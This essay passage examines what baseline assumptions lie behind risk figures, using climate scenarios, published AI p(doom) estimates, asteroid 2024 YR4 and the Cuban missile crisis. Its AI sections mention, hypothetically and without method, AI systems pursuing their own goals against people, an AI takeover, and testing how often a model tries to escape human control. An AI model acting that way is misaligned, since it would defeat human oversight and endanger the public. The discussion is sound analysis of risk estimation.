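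The climate scientist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected in *What Is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* that governments deciding how much to spend need to know whether 5.8°C is likely or remote, and will guess if the experts don't tell them. A natural guess, that every temperature in the range is equally likely, would overstate the chance of 5.8°C. Warming depends on both emissions and how strongly the climate responds to them, and it reaches 5.8°C only if both are extreme. That makes 5.8°C less likely than a temperature near the middle of the range, just as two dice total twelve less often than seven.

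Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic (2001), who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate*. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, and that nobody can measure how often a society takes one path of development or another. They feared that Schneider's approach would replace honest uncertainty with spurious expert opinion. Wigley and Raper (2001) nonetheless treated the scenarios as equally likely in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, and found a 90% probability of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C without climate policy.

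Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that giving each scenario the same weight is arbitrary, since a team that wrote more high-growth scenarios would get a higher estimate. But their position doesn't help someone who wants a single risk for the baseline. All 40 scenarios assume no new climate policy, yet they differ widely in how many children people have, how rich they become and what they invent. Anyone who wants one figure has to forecast those as well.

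The later argument over RCP8.5, a scenario with a century of very high emissions, was about whether this baseline should be called "business as usual", as many scientists and journalists called it. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the "Business as Usual" Story Is Misleading*, pointed out that it would require a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. Its designers had chosen it from the high end of the scenarios without climate policy. Hausfather and Peters thought the policies already in force would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5.

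Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the scenario in *RCP8.5 Tracks Cumulative CO2 Emissions* because total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the scenario's total. That is a good reason to use it for the next few decades, but weak evidence about how much coal people will burn in 2080. In its 2021 report, the IPCC noted that the likelihood of such high emissions was considered low, given recent developments in energy. Twenty years after the dispute with Schneider, the IPCC had begun to report how likely scenarios were, in words if not in numbers.

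This is partly because governments subsidised solar and wind power, which then became cheap. RCP8.5 may therefore still be a fair picture of a world that never had a climate policy. It became misleading when people applied it to the world of 2020, which already had climate policies. "Business as usual" can mean either world, and the difference between them grows each year that governments act.

### One estimate in four wordings

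Some of the best-known estimates of AI risk have the same ambiguity. In August 2019, Asya Bergal of the research group AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley. She asked how likely he thought it was that things would go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". According to the transcript, *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he said it felt like "80 to 90%, 90%, maybe", and immediately worried that 90% was far too confident.

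In her post introducing the interview, Bergal gave this as a 90% chance that AI systems "will be safe without additional intervention". The summary above the transcript has a narrower claim, a roughly 90% chance that AI won't cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans", even if current longtermists do nothing more. Longtermists consider improving the distant future a moral priority, and many people working on AI safety at the time were longtermists. About five months later, Rohin Shah's newsletter used a fourth wording, a 90% chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe without additional intervention by longtermists.

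A commenter on Bergal's post set out the first three wordings and asked which one Shah meant. If 90% were right for all three, AI would have almost no chance of turning out badly in any way other than extinction, a claim the commenter found much too strong. Shah chose the version in the summary. He had been thinking only of AI systems that pursue goals of their own against people's wishes, so his figure left out other risks, such as misuse. He also advised readers not to take the figure too seriously, because at another time of day, or with slightly different words, he might have said 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%. The range from 80% to 95% implies a risk of between 5% and 20%, a fourfold difference.

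The wordings also differ in whose efforts they exclude. "Without additional intervention" could mean that nobody does anything more, but the version Shah endorsed excludes only what longtermists would add and leaves everyone else free to act. His optimism depended on those other people acting. His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in minor ways first and AI researchers would fix the causes. In the discussion under the newsletter, he predicted that if everyone in the field knew that building a very capable system ran a substantial risk of destroying the world, they would wait until they had solved the safety problem. When Bergal asked how much he relied on gradual progress, he considered an AI that went from below human level to vastly above it within a week. He put the probability of doom in that case at about 70%, but had little confidence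 in that number.

Shah's 90% reflects his estimate of how well other people would respond without help from his own circle, so anyone who quotes it as the chance of survival if people do nothing has misread it.

Shah had to add the absence of longtermists to his picture of the world as a special assumption. In a later discussion he guessed that their work might halve the risk, which would make his overall estimate 5%, though he admitted he had more or less made this figure up. After thinking more about sudden jumps in ability, he raised the estimate without longtermists by about five percentage points, to 15%, and the overall estimate by about four, to 9%.

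As with the epidemics, parts of the estimate can be tested. Shah told AI Impacts that historical case studies could change his mind about how AI researchers would handle problems by default. A commenter on the newsletter offered the case of the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. Citing the crash investigators' report, the commenter argued that the developers had used a crude fix to cover up the car's inability to tell safe situations from dangerous ones, when they should have solved the problem. Shah agreed that this was evidence against his position. One crash can't show how developers would behave if they thought everyone's lives were at stake, but a long record of such fixes would make his 90% hard to defend.

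Shah now leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he called catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but said that no argument had persuaded him to expect it by default. He gave no probability. He also thinks the safety teams inside AI companies are probably the biggest technical influence on how safe AI systems are. It isn't clear whether his "by default" includes the work of these teams. If it does, some of what counted as additional intervention in 2019 is now part of the baseline.

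### Three figures of ten per cent

Shah's original figure implies a risk of about 10%. Two other well-known estimates from the same period were also 10%, but each measured something different.

In the same series of AI Impacts interviews, the safety researcher Paul Christiano thought, according to Rohin Shah's summary, that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could bring this down to 5%. The 10% figure assumes something like the small effort of 2019. If a concerted effort had a 50% chance of happening, the expected loss would be about 7.5%.

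Several readers of the newsletter pointed out that a 10% loss of expected value differs from a 10% probability of catastrophe. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In the first, the future would be worth 100 units without an AI catastrophe, and the probability of one is 5%. In the second, other dangers will probably ruin the future anyway, so it would be worth only 10 units, and the probability of an AI catastrophe is 60%. The expected value without AI catastrophes is 55 units, and the expected loss is 0.5 × 100 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 5.5 units. That is a 10% loss, but the probability of catastrophe is 32.5%. One reader compared this with falling from a 90-storey building, where nearly all the value left is in the unlikely cases with a net. Christiano later gave probabilities directly, putting the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in *My Views on "Doom"* (2023).

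The philosopher Toby Ord gave the third figure in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the risk of existential catastrophe from all causes in the next hundred years at one in six, and the risk from AI that doesn't share human values at one in ten. He explained that these figures allow for the possibility that "we get our act together and start taking these risks very seriously". Figures that assumed business as usual would have been substantially higher, and he thought they would have misled readers about what was actually going to happen. He compared humanity's course to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and expected people to remove one before pulling the trigger.

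Two bullets in six chambers make a risk of one in three, so in Ord's analogy humanity's response halves the risk to one in six. Because his one in six includes that response, it corresponds to the worked example's overall risk of 16.4%, not the 27% risk without the policy. If the response also halves the risk from AI alone, his 10% would be about 20% under business as usual.

Ord and Shah also had different events in mind. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord mostly discusses an AI system that seizes control of the future, but he adds that its builders may be trying to win wars or maximise profits, and that AI poses other threats. A list of people with a p(doom) of 10% that included Shah, Christiano and Ord would combine Shah's estimate of the risk without one group's help, Christiano's estimate of the loss of value without a concerted effort, and Ord's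 forecast, which already includes the response.

A survey could have asked everyone the same question, but choosing that question isn't easy. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed people working on long-term risks from AI and published the answers as *"Existential Risk from AI" Survey Results*. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI ...". He also asked how likely this was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Among the 44 people who answered, the median was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second.

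Both questions required respondents to forecast how much research there would actually be and then decide whether a lack of it was to blame for the loss; neither asked them to imagine that research stops. Whether a lack of research was to blame depends on what "enough" means. If it means as much as preventing the loss would take, then nearly every accident that research could have prevented counts, including one that a simple ban would also have prevented. If it means a reasonable amount, a catastrophe could happen even though humanity did enough. So two respondents with identical expectations could give different answers.

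### What a baseline can take away

These estimates suggest that "without further intervention" could mean that one group makes no new effort, that nobody adopts a new policy, or that people don't react even to danger they can see. The three meanings give very different figures in the worked example.

Suppose safety campaigners raise the probability that society adopts the policy when the danger is high from 0.5 to 0.7. Without them, the risk under high danger is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50%, or 35%, and the overall risk is 19.4%. To work out the risk if nobody reacts to anything, we have to invent two more numbers. The table's 50% for high danger without the policy assumes that engineers still repair faults and companies still withdraw products that misbehave. If they did neither, the risk might be 90% when the danger is high and 20% when it is low, an average of 55%.

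| Assumption | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| People do whatever they are likely to do | 16.4% |
| Safety campaigners make no further effort | 19.4% |
| Nobody puts the safety policy in place | 27% |
| Nobody reacts to danger at all | 55% |

The figure without the campaigners is the right one for somebody deciding whether to fund them, and it is mostly a forecast of what everyone else would do. If other people took up part of the work, so that the probability of adoption fell only to 0.6, the risk would be 17.9%. It can also be hard to say where the group's influence ends, because an engineer who has never heard of longtermism may have learned a safety method from a paper by someone motivated by it.

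A baseline without new policy can be more precise, especially with a date, such as "no law on AI beyond those in force on 1 October 2026". The date stops the baseline from moving as governments act. But how companies behave without a new law may depend on why it failed. They may take extra care to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity if a president vetoes it against the public's wishes, and less care if it fails because nobody is worried. The 27% is based on the assumption that blocking the policy changes nothing else, so anyone who applies it to a real veto has to judge whether that is close enough to the truth.

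The baseline in which nobody reacts at all is the hardest to make sense of. The epidemiologists could use something like it because a virus spreads without anyone deciding that it should. They assumed that people's contacts stayed at their earlier level and projected the spread from there. Their baseline was unrealistic, since people stop attending funerals when the mourners start to die, but its meaning was clear.

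Advanced AI develops only if people design each system, test it and decide whether to build the next one, and they make these decisions by reacting to what the last one did. Shah told Wiblin that before each launch his company tests, for instance, whether a model will incite violence, and cancels the launch if the results are bad enough. A company that never responded to a fault would struggle to make a working product, let alone one that could threaten humanity. If "no reaction" rules out all such corrections, there may be no possible way to reach advanced AI without breaking that condition. If it rules out only reactions to serious danger, someone has to say which faults are serious, and whether a company that sees a frightening result would carry on as planned or build something else.

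People can still react too little or too late. A commenter on Shah's newsletter feared that AI companies would behave like the energy industry, parts of which played down warnings about climate change because their products were profitable. Shah replied that climate change does little harm to the heads of energy companies, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill the heads of AI companies along with everyone else. Another commenter doubted that the warnings would come in time, because a system capable of a disaster frightening enough to change the industry might be almost capable of a global one.

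People could really behave in any of these ways, so a forecaster could estimate the risk under each. For example, she might assume that companies fix only the faults that lose them customers, and that governments act as slowly as they did on climate change.

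## Whether a later reconstruction could recover the number

People will follow only one of these courses, and anyone alive in 2100 will know which. Suppose there has been no AI catastrophe by then, and an investigator with far more knowledge and computing power than anyone has today asks what p(doom) was in October 2026. If the number was a fact about the world, she might hope to find it, much as a historian can find out what bread cost in 1926.

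Her question could mean several things, and whether each was a fact about 2026 depends on what probability is.

| What she tries to recover | When it was a fact about 2026 | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the catastrophe happened | Only if the world of 2026 had already settled it, as determinism implies | Nothing, since she is alive |
| The credence that the evidence of 2026 supported | If evidence supports particular degrees of belief, as Williamson holds | The evidence people had, and a way to weigh it |
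| The chance of catastrophe in October 2026 | If the world contains chances, as Popper and Lewis held | The state of the world then, and laws that give the chances |
| The risk under a policy nobody adopted | If claims about what an untried policy would have done are true or false | A correct causal model |

The answers can differ widely. Suppose that, in the worked example, the danger was in fact high, society adopted the policy and no catastrophe followed. The evidence in the table supported a credence of 16.4%, the chance before the vote was 29%, and the risk without the policy was 50%. If an investigator reported one of these figures as "the p(doom) of 2026", it would be correct for only one of the three quantities.

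De Finetti would tell a later researcher to look up the figures people stated in 2026, because in his view there was no other probability to find. Someone who thinks the evidence justified only a range would expect her to recover a range.

### An asteroid with an unknown orbit

Astronomers have already done a small version of this exercise. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, and automated systems soon calculated a small probability that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), that probability reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations lowered it to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28%, and within days to 0.004%.

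By the European Space Agency's own calculations, the impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 peaked at 2.8% and then fell to 0.001% (*Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, 2025). ESA describes this as a well-understood pattern, in which an asteroid's impact probability often rises before it drops to zero.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere on a line 1.3 million km long, and astronomers consider every point equally likely. Earth is about 13,000 km wide, so it covers 1% of the line. Better measurements then shorten the line to 430,000 km. If Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3%. When astronomers shorten the line again and Earth is no longer on it, the probability falls to zero.

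The asteroid stayed on its path throughout. The probability that it would hit the Moon remained at 4.3% until February 2026, when the James Webb Space Telescope observed it twice more. NASA then ruled out a lunar impact and explained that the new result reflected better precision "rather than a shift in its orbital path". By May 2026 astronomers had published an orbit that also rules out a collision with Earth for the next 100 years, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026).

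Anyone can still recover the 3.1% as the credence that the evidence supported by repeating the calculation with only the measurements made up to 18 February 2025. The gap between 3.1% and 2.8% suggests that the answer depends slightly on the method, but an estimate of 30% would have been a mistake on that evidence.

Astronomers were measuring the asteroid's orbit, and a precise enough orbit gives an impact probability of 0 or 100%, so more data would never have revealed a true 3%. Random events on a small scale can hardly move a rock by thousands of kilometres in eight years, so the chance of an impact was probably close to zero on the day of the discovery. When its figure was 2.3%, NASA wrote that with more observations the asteroid's "impact probability will become better known", which misleadingly makes the probability sound like the quantity being measured.

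The asteroid is an easy case because everyone agreed about gravity and about how large telescope errors can be. The 3.1% was also the risk if nobody tried to deflect the asteroid, and gravity alone was enough to define that baseline. An investigator studying AI would have neither advantage. She could collect everything that people knew in October 2026 and still find, as people did then, that the optimist and the pessimist weighed it differently.

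### What historians learned about the Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis is a closer comparison, because the danger depended on what people decided. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. After 13 days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them.

President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, cites this from a 1965 book by Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, along with the views of other participants. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, estimated the risk at one in 100. Douglas Dillon, who sat on the committee advising Kennedy, said its members hadn't thought there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, feared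 he might not live to see another Saturday night.

These men weren't all talking about the same event. In Sorensen's version, Kennedy spoke of war, while Dillon spoke of a nuclear exchange, which was less likely because a war might have stayed conventional. In a 1997 review, Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute, gives Kennedy's figure as one in three and applies it to nuclear war. Blanton also says that Kennedy made the estimate after the crisis, by which time Kennedy knew how it had ended, so the figure was already a reconstruction.

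Surviving a crisis is only weak evidence about whose estimate of the risk was right. The chance of survival was 99% if the risk was 1%, and 60% if the risk was 40%. A historian who initially considered these two risk estimates equally likely should be only 62% confident in the lower one after taking survival into account.

Archives and interviews were more informative, but they took decades to become available. Blanton found that by September 1994 the Russian archives had released only 700 pages on the crisis. The Russian Ministry of Defence declassified more files in May 2022, according to the Wilson Center, and historians used them to show that the Soviet operation was much less carefully planned than it had seemed.

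Some discoveries made the crisis look more dangerous. At a conference in Havana in 1992, McNamara learned that Soviet nuclear warheads were already in Cuba when the Americans discovered the missiles. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* in Foreign Affairs, the Soviet force had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons, meant for battlefield use, and the local commander could have fired them without codes or further orders from Moscow. American destroyers had also attacked three submarines without knowing that each carried a nuclear torpedo. Blanton, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn’t What It Used to Be*, adds that the fighters sent up over Alaska to protect an off-course American spy plane carried nuclear missiles. He thinks the crisis was more dangerous than policymakers believed at the time.

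Other discoveries made deliberate escalation look less likely. Transcripts of Kennedy's meetings show that he was trying hard to avoid an invasion. In 1987 his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, revealed that Kennedy had been prepared to offer a public trade of the missiles in Cuba for American ones in Turkey if the crisis had gone on much longer.

These two kinds of discovery can largely offset each other, as in this example with invented numbers. A historian in 1970 might have given a 40% probability to an invasion of Cuba and a 10% probability to a nuclear response if one took place, which makes a 4% risk by that route. After reading the new records, she might lower the first figure to 10% and raise the second to 60%. The risk would then be 6%, only slightly higher than before, even though both of her estimates had changed a lot.

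Hellman puts the probability of escalation to full-scale nuclear war at more than 10%, because he judges that humanity wouldn't have much chance of surviving ten crises like this one. At exactly 10% per crisis, the probability of surviving ten is about 35%, so his judgement fits a figure somewhat above 10%. Like Bundy's estimate, his still comes from a general impression of the evidence.

Historians still disagree about how close the Cuban missile crisis came to nuclear war. A review of Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly* in The American Scholar contrasts Theodore Voorhees, who argues that there was never much danger because both leaders were determined to avoid war, with Martin Sherwin, who credits "plain dumb luck". Plokhy sides with Sherwin. His evidence includes an incident on the submarine B-59. After surfacing, its captain mistook an American plane's flares and warning shots for an attack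 and ordered a dive so that he could fire his nuclear torpedo. A signals officer whose lamp had caught in the hatch blocked the captain's way, which gave him time to see a message of apology from an American destroyer. The reviewer isn't sure the account can be trusted. If it is accurate, nuclear war was far more likely during those few seconds than it had been that morning, so a historian trying to recover the probability has to specify the moment it applies to.

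Foreign Affairs concludes that later discoveries have "done nothing to lengthen" Kennedy's odds. This is plausible as a claim about how dangerous the crisis was, but it doesn't show that his estimate was good. Kennedy didn't know about most of the tactical weapons or about the torpedoes. If one in three was sensible given what he knew, someone who also knew about these weapons should have given a higher figure. If one in three is still about right once they are taken into account, then either Kennedy was too pessimistic for the evidence he had, or what historians later learned about the two leaders' caution offset the added danger from the weapons.

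The new records are most useful for judging the invasion Kennedy rejected. According to Foreign Affairs, it would probably have led to a nuclear response. A historian can reach that conclusion from what weapons were in Cuba and who could fire them, without estimating how likely Kennedy was to invade.

Comparisons can also be easier to recover than percentages. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Allegedly Unique Events* (2019) asks people who deny that unique events have probabilities whether nuclear war was really no more likely during the crisis than soon afterwards, when the two governments had set up a hotline and signed a test-ban treaty. Almost everyone would say it was more likely during the crisis. Bundy and Kennedy could both have agreed, though their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than 30.

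### Running history again

An investigator with enough computing power might try to replace these judgements with a count. She would simulate the world of October 2026, run it forward thousands of times and see how often AI caused a catastrophe.

If physics is deterministic, an exact copy of that world does the same thing every time. She knows that humanity survived, so she also knows that every run will end in survival and the frequency of catastrophe will be zero. To get any other figure, she has to change something between runs, and the result depends on what she changes.

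The missile crisis shows how much that choice matters. The journalist Michael Dobbs argues that the real danger came from unpredictable events that neither leader fully controlled. To test this, she could keep Kennedy and Khrushchev as they were and change the winds, the radio reception and the position of a signal lamp. Or she could replace Kennedy with other politicians who might have won the 1960 election. If Voorhees is right that two cautious men kept the peace, replacing Kennedy would remove what made the crisis safe. More wars would result, and Voorhees could fairly object that those wars had never threatened the actual world.

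The size of the changes also matters. List and Pivato's sequence, for example, turns a starting number into As and Bs by a fixed rule. Suppose the tenth letter represents the outcome, with A for catastrophe and B for survival. If the starting number is exactly 1/7, the tenth letter is always B. If the investigator changes the starting number by up to a millionth, the difference doubles at each of the nine steps but is still at most about 0.0005, so no run ends in catastrophe. If she changes it by up to a hundredth, the final numbers spread over the whole range and about half the runs end in catastrophe.

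By the fortieth letter, the choice of size hardly matters. The difference has doubled 39 times, growing about 550 billion-fold, so even changes of a millionth produce A and B about equally often. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré explained roulette in a similar way. A slightly harder push moves the ball to a different pocket, so almost any smooth spread of pushes gives red and black equal shares.

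This is the most promising way for physics to keep the choice from being arbitrary. Suppose the investigator tried many kinds and sizes of small change, from a single molecule to a gust of wind, and AI caused a catastrophe in about 12% of the runs each time. She could then reasonably say that the chance in October 2026 was 12%. But if the frequency rose steadily from 2% to 40% as she made the changes larger, the runs would give her no reason to pick one figure over another.

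Even if the frequency were stable across runs, it might not be the number people had in mind. Small disturbances can change who is ill on the day of a vote, but they can't make an unreliable training method reliable. If the danger in the worked example was high in 2026, it would be high in every run, and she would never find catastrophes in 16.4% of them. To get that figure, she would have to make the danger low in half the runs, and she would choose half because people in 2026 didn't know whether it was high or low.

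Quantum physics might mean she doesn't have to choose what to vary, because either random collapses or the weights of branches would determine how often each future occurs. The chance would then be a fact about 2026, but she still couldn't recover it exactly, because no measurement can reveal the complete quantum state of a single system and the world of 2026 will be gone by then.

Alternatively, she could choose a level of description. She would hold fixed everything at that level, such as laws, companies and public events, and vary the particles in every way compatible with it. Statistical mechanics offers a standard way to weight the arrangements of particles, but it doesn't determine which level to use. She could reasonably hold fixed only what a well-informed person could have known in October 2026, but her simulation would then estimate the credence that the evidence supported, with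 more computing power than anyone had at the time.

One part of the AI case is easier to repeat than anything in 1962, because a company can keep an exact copy of an AI system, while nobody can rerun Kennedy's decisions. If the systems of 2026 survive, the investigator could put one of them into ten thousand slightly different situations and count how often it tried to escape human control. She could base the situations on records of how people really used it, so she would have less to invent. She would learn a good deal about whether the danger was high or low, but very little about how close the vote was.

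### Knowing how it turned out

Any reconstruction that relies on judgement has to deal with hindsight bias. People who know a result tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who didn't know how the war ended gave a British victory a probability of about 34%. Readers who were first told that the British won said the probability had been about 57%.

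The effect also appeared when the reported outcome was false. When Fischhoff told other readers that the Gurkhas had won, they put the probability of a Gurkha victory at about 38% on average, compared with 21% among readers who weren't told the outcome. Asking people to answer as if they didn't know the result didn't remove the bias, which Fischhoff called "creeping determinism".

People who reach 2100 safely will therefore probably find a p(doom) of 20% more foolish than it was. Some of their change of mind may be justified, because survival is evidence that the chance was low, but it isn't evidence about what people should have believed beforehand. In the worked example, the table supports a credence of 16.4% however the century ends.

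Experts may resist the idea that things could have gone differently, especially if they have a theory of why they didn't. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied professional observers of world politics. Those who believed strongly in general laws of history and liked settled answers were more likely to deny that an outcome they had already explained had been a close call. But the more effort experts put into imagining alternatives, the more likely they were to assign too much probability to too many of them. Historians who spend years studying near misses may therefore overestimate the danger, for the same reason that Fischhoff's readers underestimated it.

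Unlike Fischhoff's readers, the investigator could avoid hindsight bias by building an AI system that had read nothing written after October 2026 and asking it for a probability. The system wouldn't know the result, but neither did the people living in October 2026, and their estimates ranged from below 1% to 99.99%. The system's answer would depend on how its builders had taught it to weigh evidence.

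### Survival as evidence

How far survival should lower an estimate of the earlier chance is a matter of arithmetic. In the worked example, the chance of catastrophe before the vote was 29% if the danger was high and 3.8% if it was low, so the probability of survival was 71% or 96.2%. If each level of danger had a probability of 0.5, the overall probability of survival was

0.5 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 0.962 = 0.836.

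By Bayes' rule, the probability that the danger was high, given survival, is 0.355 / 0.836, or 42.5%. The investigator's estimate of the earlier chance is therefore

0.425 × 29% + 0.575 × 3.8% = 14.5%.

She then finds in an archive that society adopted the policy. High danger, adoption and survival had a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.80, or 0.28. Low danger, adoption and survival had a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.98, or 0.049. The probability that the danger was high is now 0.28 / 0.329, or 85.1%, and her estimate becomes

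0.851 × 29% + 0.149 × 3.8% = 25.2%.

| What the investigator knows | Probability that the danger was high | Estimate of the chance before the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Only the table | 50% | 16.4% |
| Humanity survived | 42.5% | 14.5% |
| Humanity survived without the policy | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| Humanity survived with the policy | 85.1% | 25.2% |

Survival is weak evidence that the danger was low, because humanity would probably have survived even if it was high. The policy is much stronger evidence that the danger was high, since society was seven times as likely to adopt it in that case. People in 2100 could reasonably conclude that the danger had been greater than the onlooker in 2026 believed, even though nothing went wrong.

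These estimates assume that the level of danger was already fixed in 2026. If it wasn't, the chance in 2026 was 16.4%, whatever she learns about later events.

Survival is stronger evidence against a risk that people face repeatedly. Hellman uses it to estimate the annual risk of a major nuclear war. If the risk were 10% a year, the probability of sixty years without such a war would be only about one in 400, so he rules that figure out. But the probability would be about 55% at a risk of 1% a year and 94% at 0.1%, so sixty years without war is hardly enough to distinguish between those two risks. For that he relies on near misses. He compares each year to the toss of a weighted coin that has always landed on the safe side, and argues that it matters whether the coin fell flat every time or once teetered on its edge, as he thinks it did in 1962.

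Some writers argue that survivors can't use their own history in this way. Because nobody can look back on a disaster that killed everyone, they think the record will always make such disasters look rarer than they are. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the gap makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk.

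To illustrate his reasoning, suppose there are two theories about a type of disaster that has a 50% chance of ending all life whenever it occurs. (Thomas uses 10%, but a larger figure makes the effect easier to see.) The probability of such a disaster in a given period is 40% on the first theory and 20% on the second. People who are alive at the end of the period find traces of one. The probability of a disaster that leaves survivors is 20% on the first theory and 10% on the second, so the evidence favours the first by two to one. The ratio would be the same, 40 to 20, if these disasters never killed anyone, so the survivors don't have to correct for the histories they couldn't have seen.

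Those who believe in the shadow are right about one step, which is that looking only at periods with survivors understates the rate of disaster. On the first theory, 25% of the periods that end with survivors contain a disaster (20 out of 80), although the true rate is 40%. On the second, the figure is 11.1% (10 out of 90). If we take survival for granted, the traces favour the first theory by 2.25 to one. But survival itself favours the second theory, because its probability was 80% on the first and 90% on the second. Multiplying 2.25 by 80/90 gives exactly 2, so the evidence as a whole favours the first theory by two to one.

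Thomas argues that survivors can learn from their survival even though they were bound to observe it, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could easily have had different evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a large firing squad and survives because every shot misses. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but it would still be sensible for him to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. If Thomas is right, the investigator can use survival as evidence, just as she did when she lowered 16.4% to 14.5%.

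### Whether the policy prevented a catastrophe

People in 2100 may care less about the size of the risk than about whether the safety policy saved them. Suppose the investigator has established that the danger was high. In that case, the risk was 20% with the policy and 50% without it. Out of 100 such worlds, 80 would survive with the policy and 50 without it. She lives in one of the 80 and wants to know the probability that her world would have suffered a catastrophe if the vote had gone the other way.

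From the table, the probability that the policy saved her world could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%. If the policy never causes a catastrophe that wouldn't have happened otherwise, it saves 30 of the 100 worlds, and the probability that hers is one of them is 30/80, or 37.5%. But it might prevent some catastrophes and cause others, for instance by driving research into secret laboratories. In the extreme case, it saves all 50 worlds that would have a catastrophe without it and causes catastrophes in 20 that would have been safe, so the probability for her world is 50/80, or 62.5%. Evidence from other civilisations wouldn't narrow the range by itself, because each of them either adopts the policy or doesn't, and nobody sees what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

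A perfect simulation of 2026, though useless for counting frequencies, could show exactly that, because she could reverse the vote, leave everything else alone and watch what happened. But she would have to choose how to reverse it. She could change one legislator's mind, keep three at home with flu or miscount the ballots, and each of these would change other things too. Over several decades, those changes could grow enough to determine whether there was a catastrophe, whatever the policy did. If some ways of reversing the vote led to catastrophe and others didn't, she would have to decide how much weight to give each of them.
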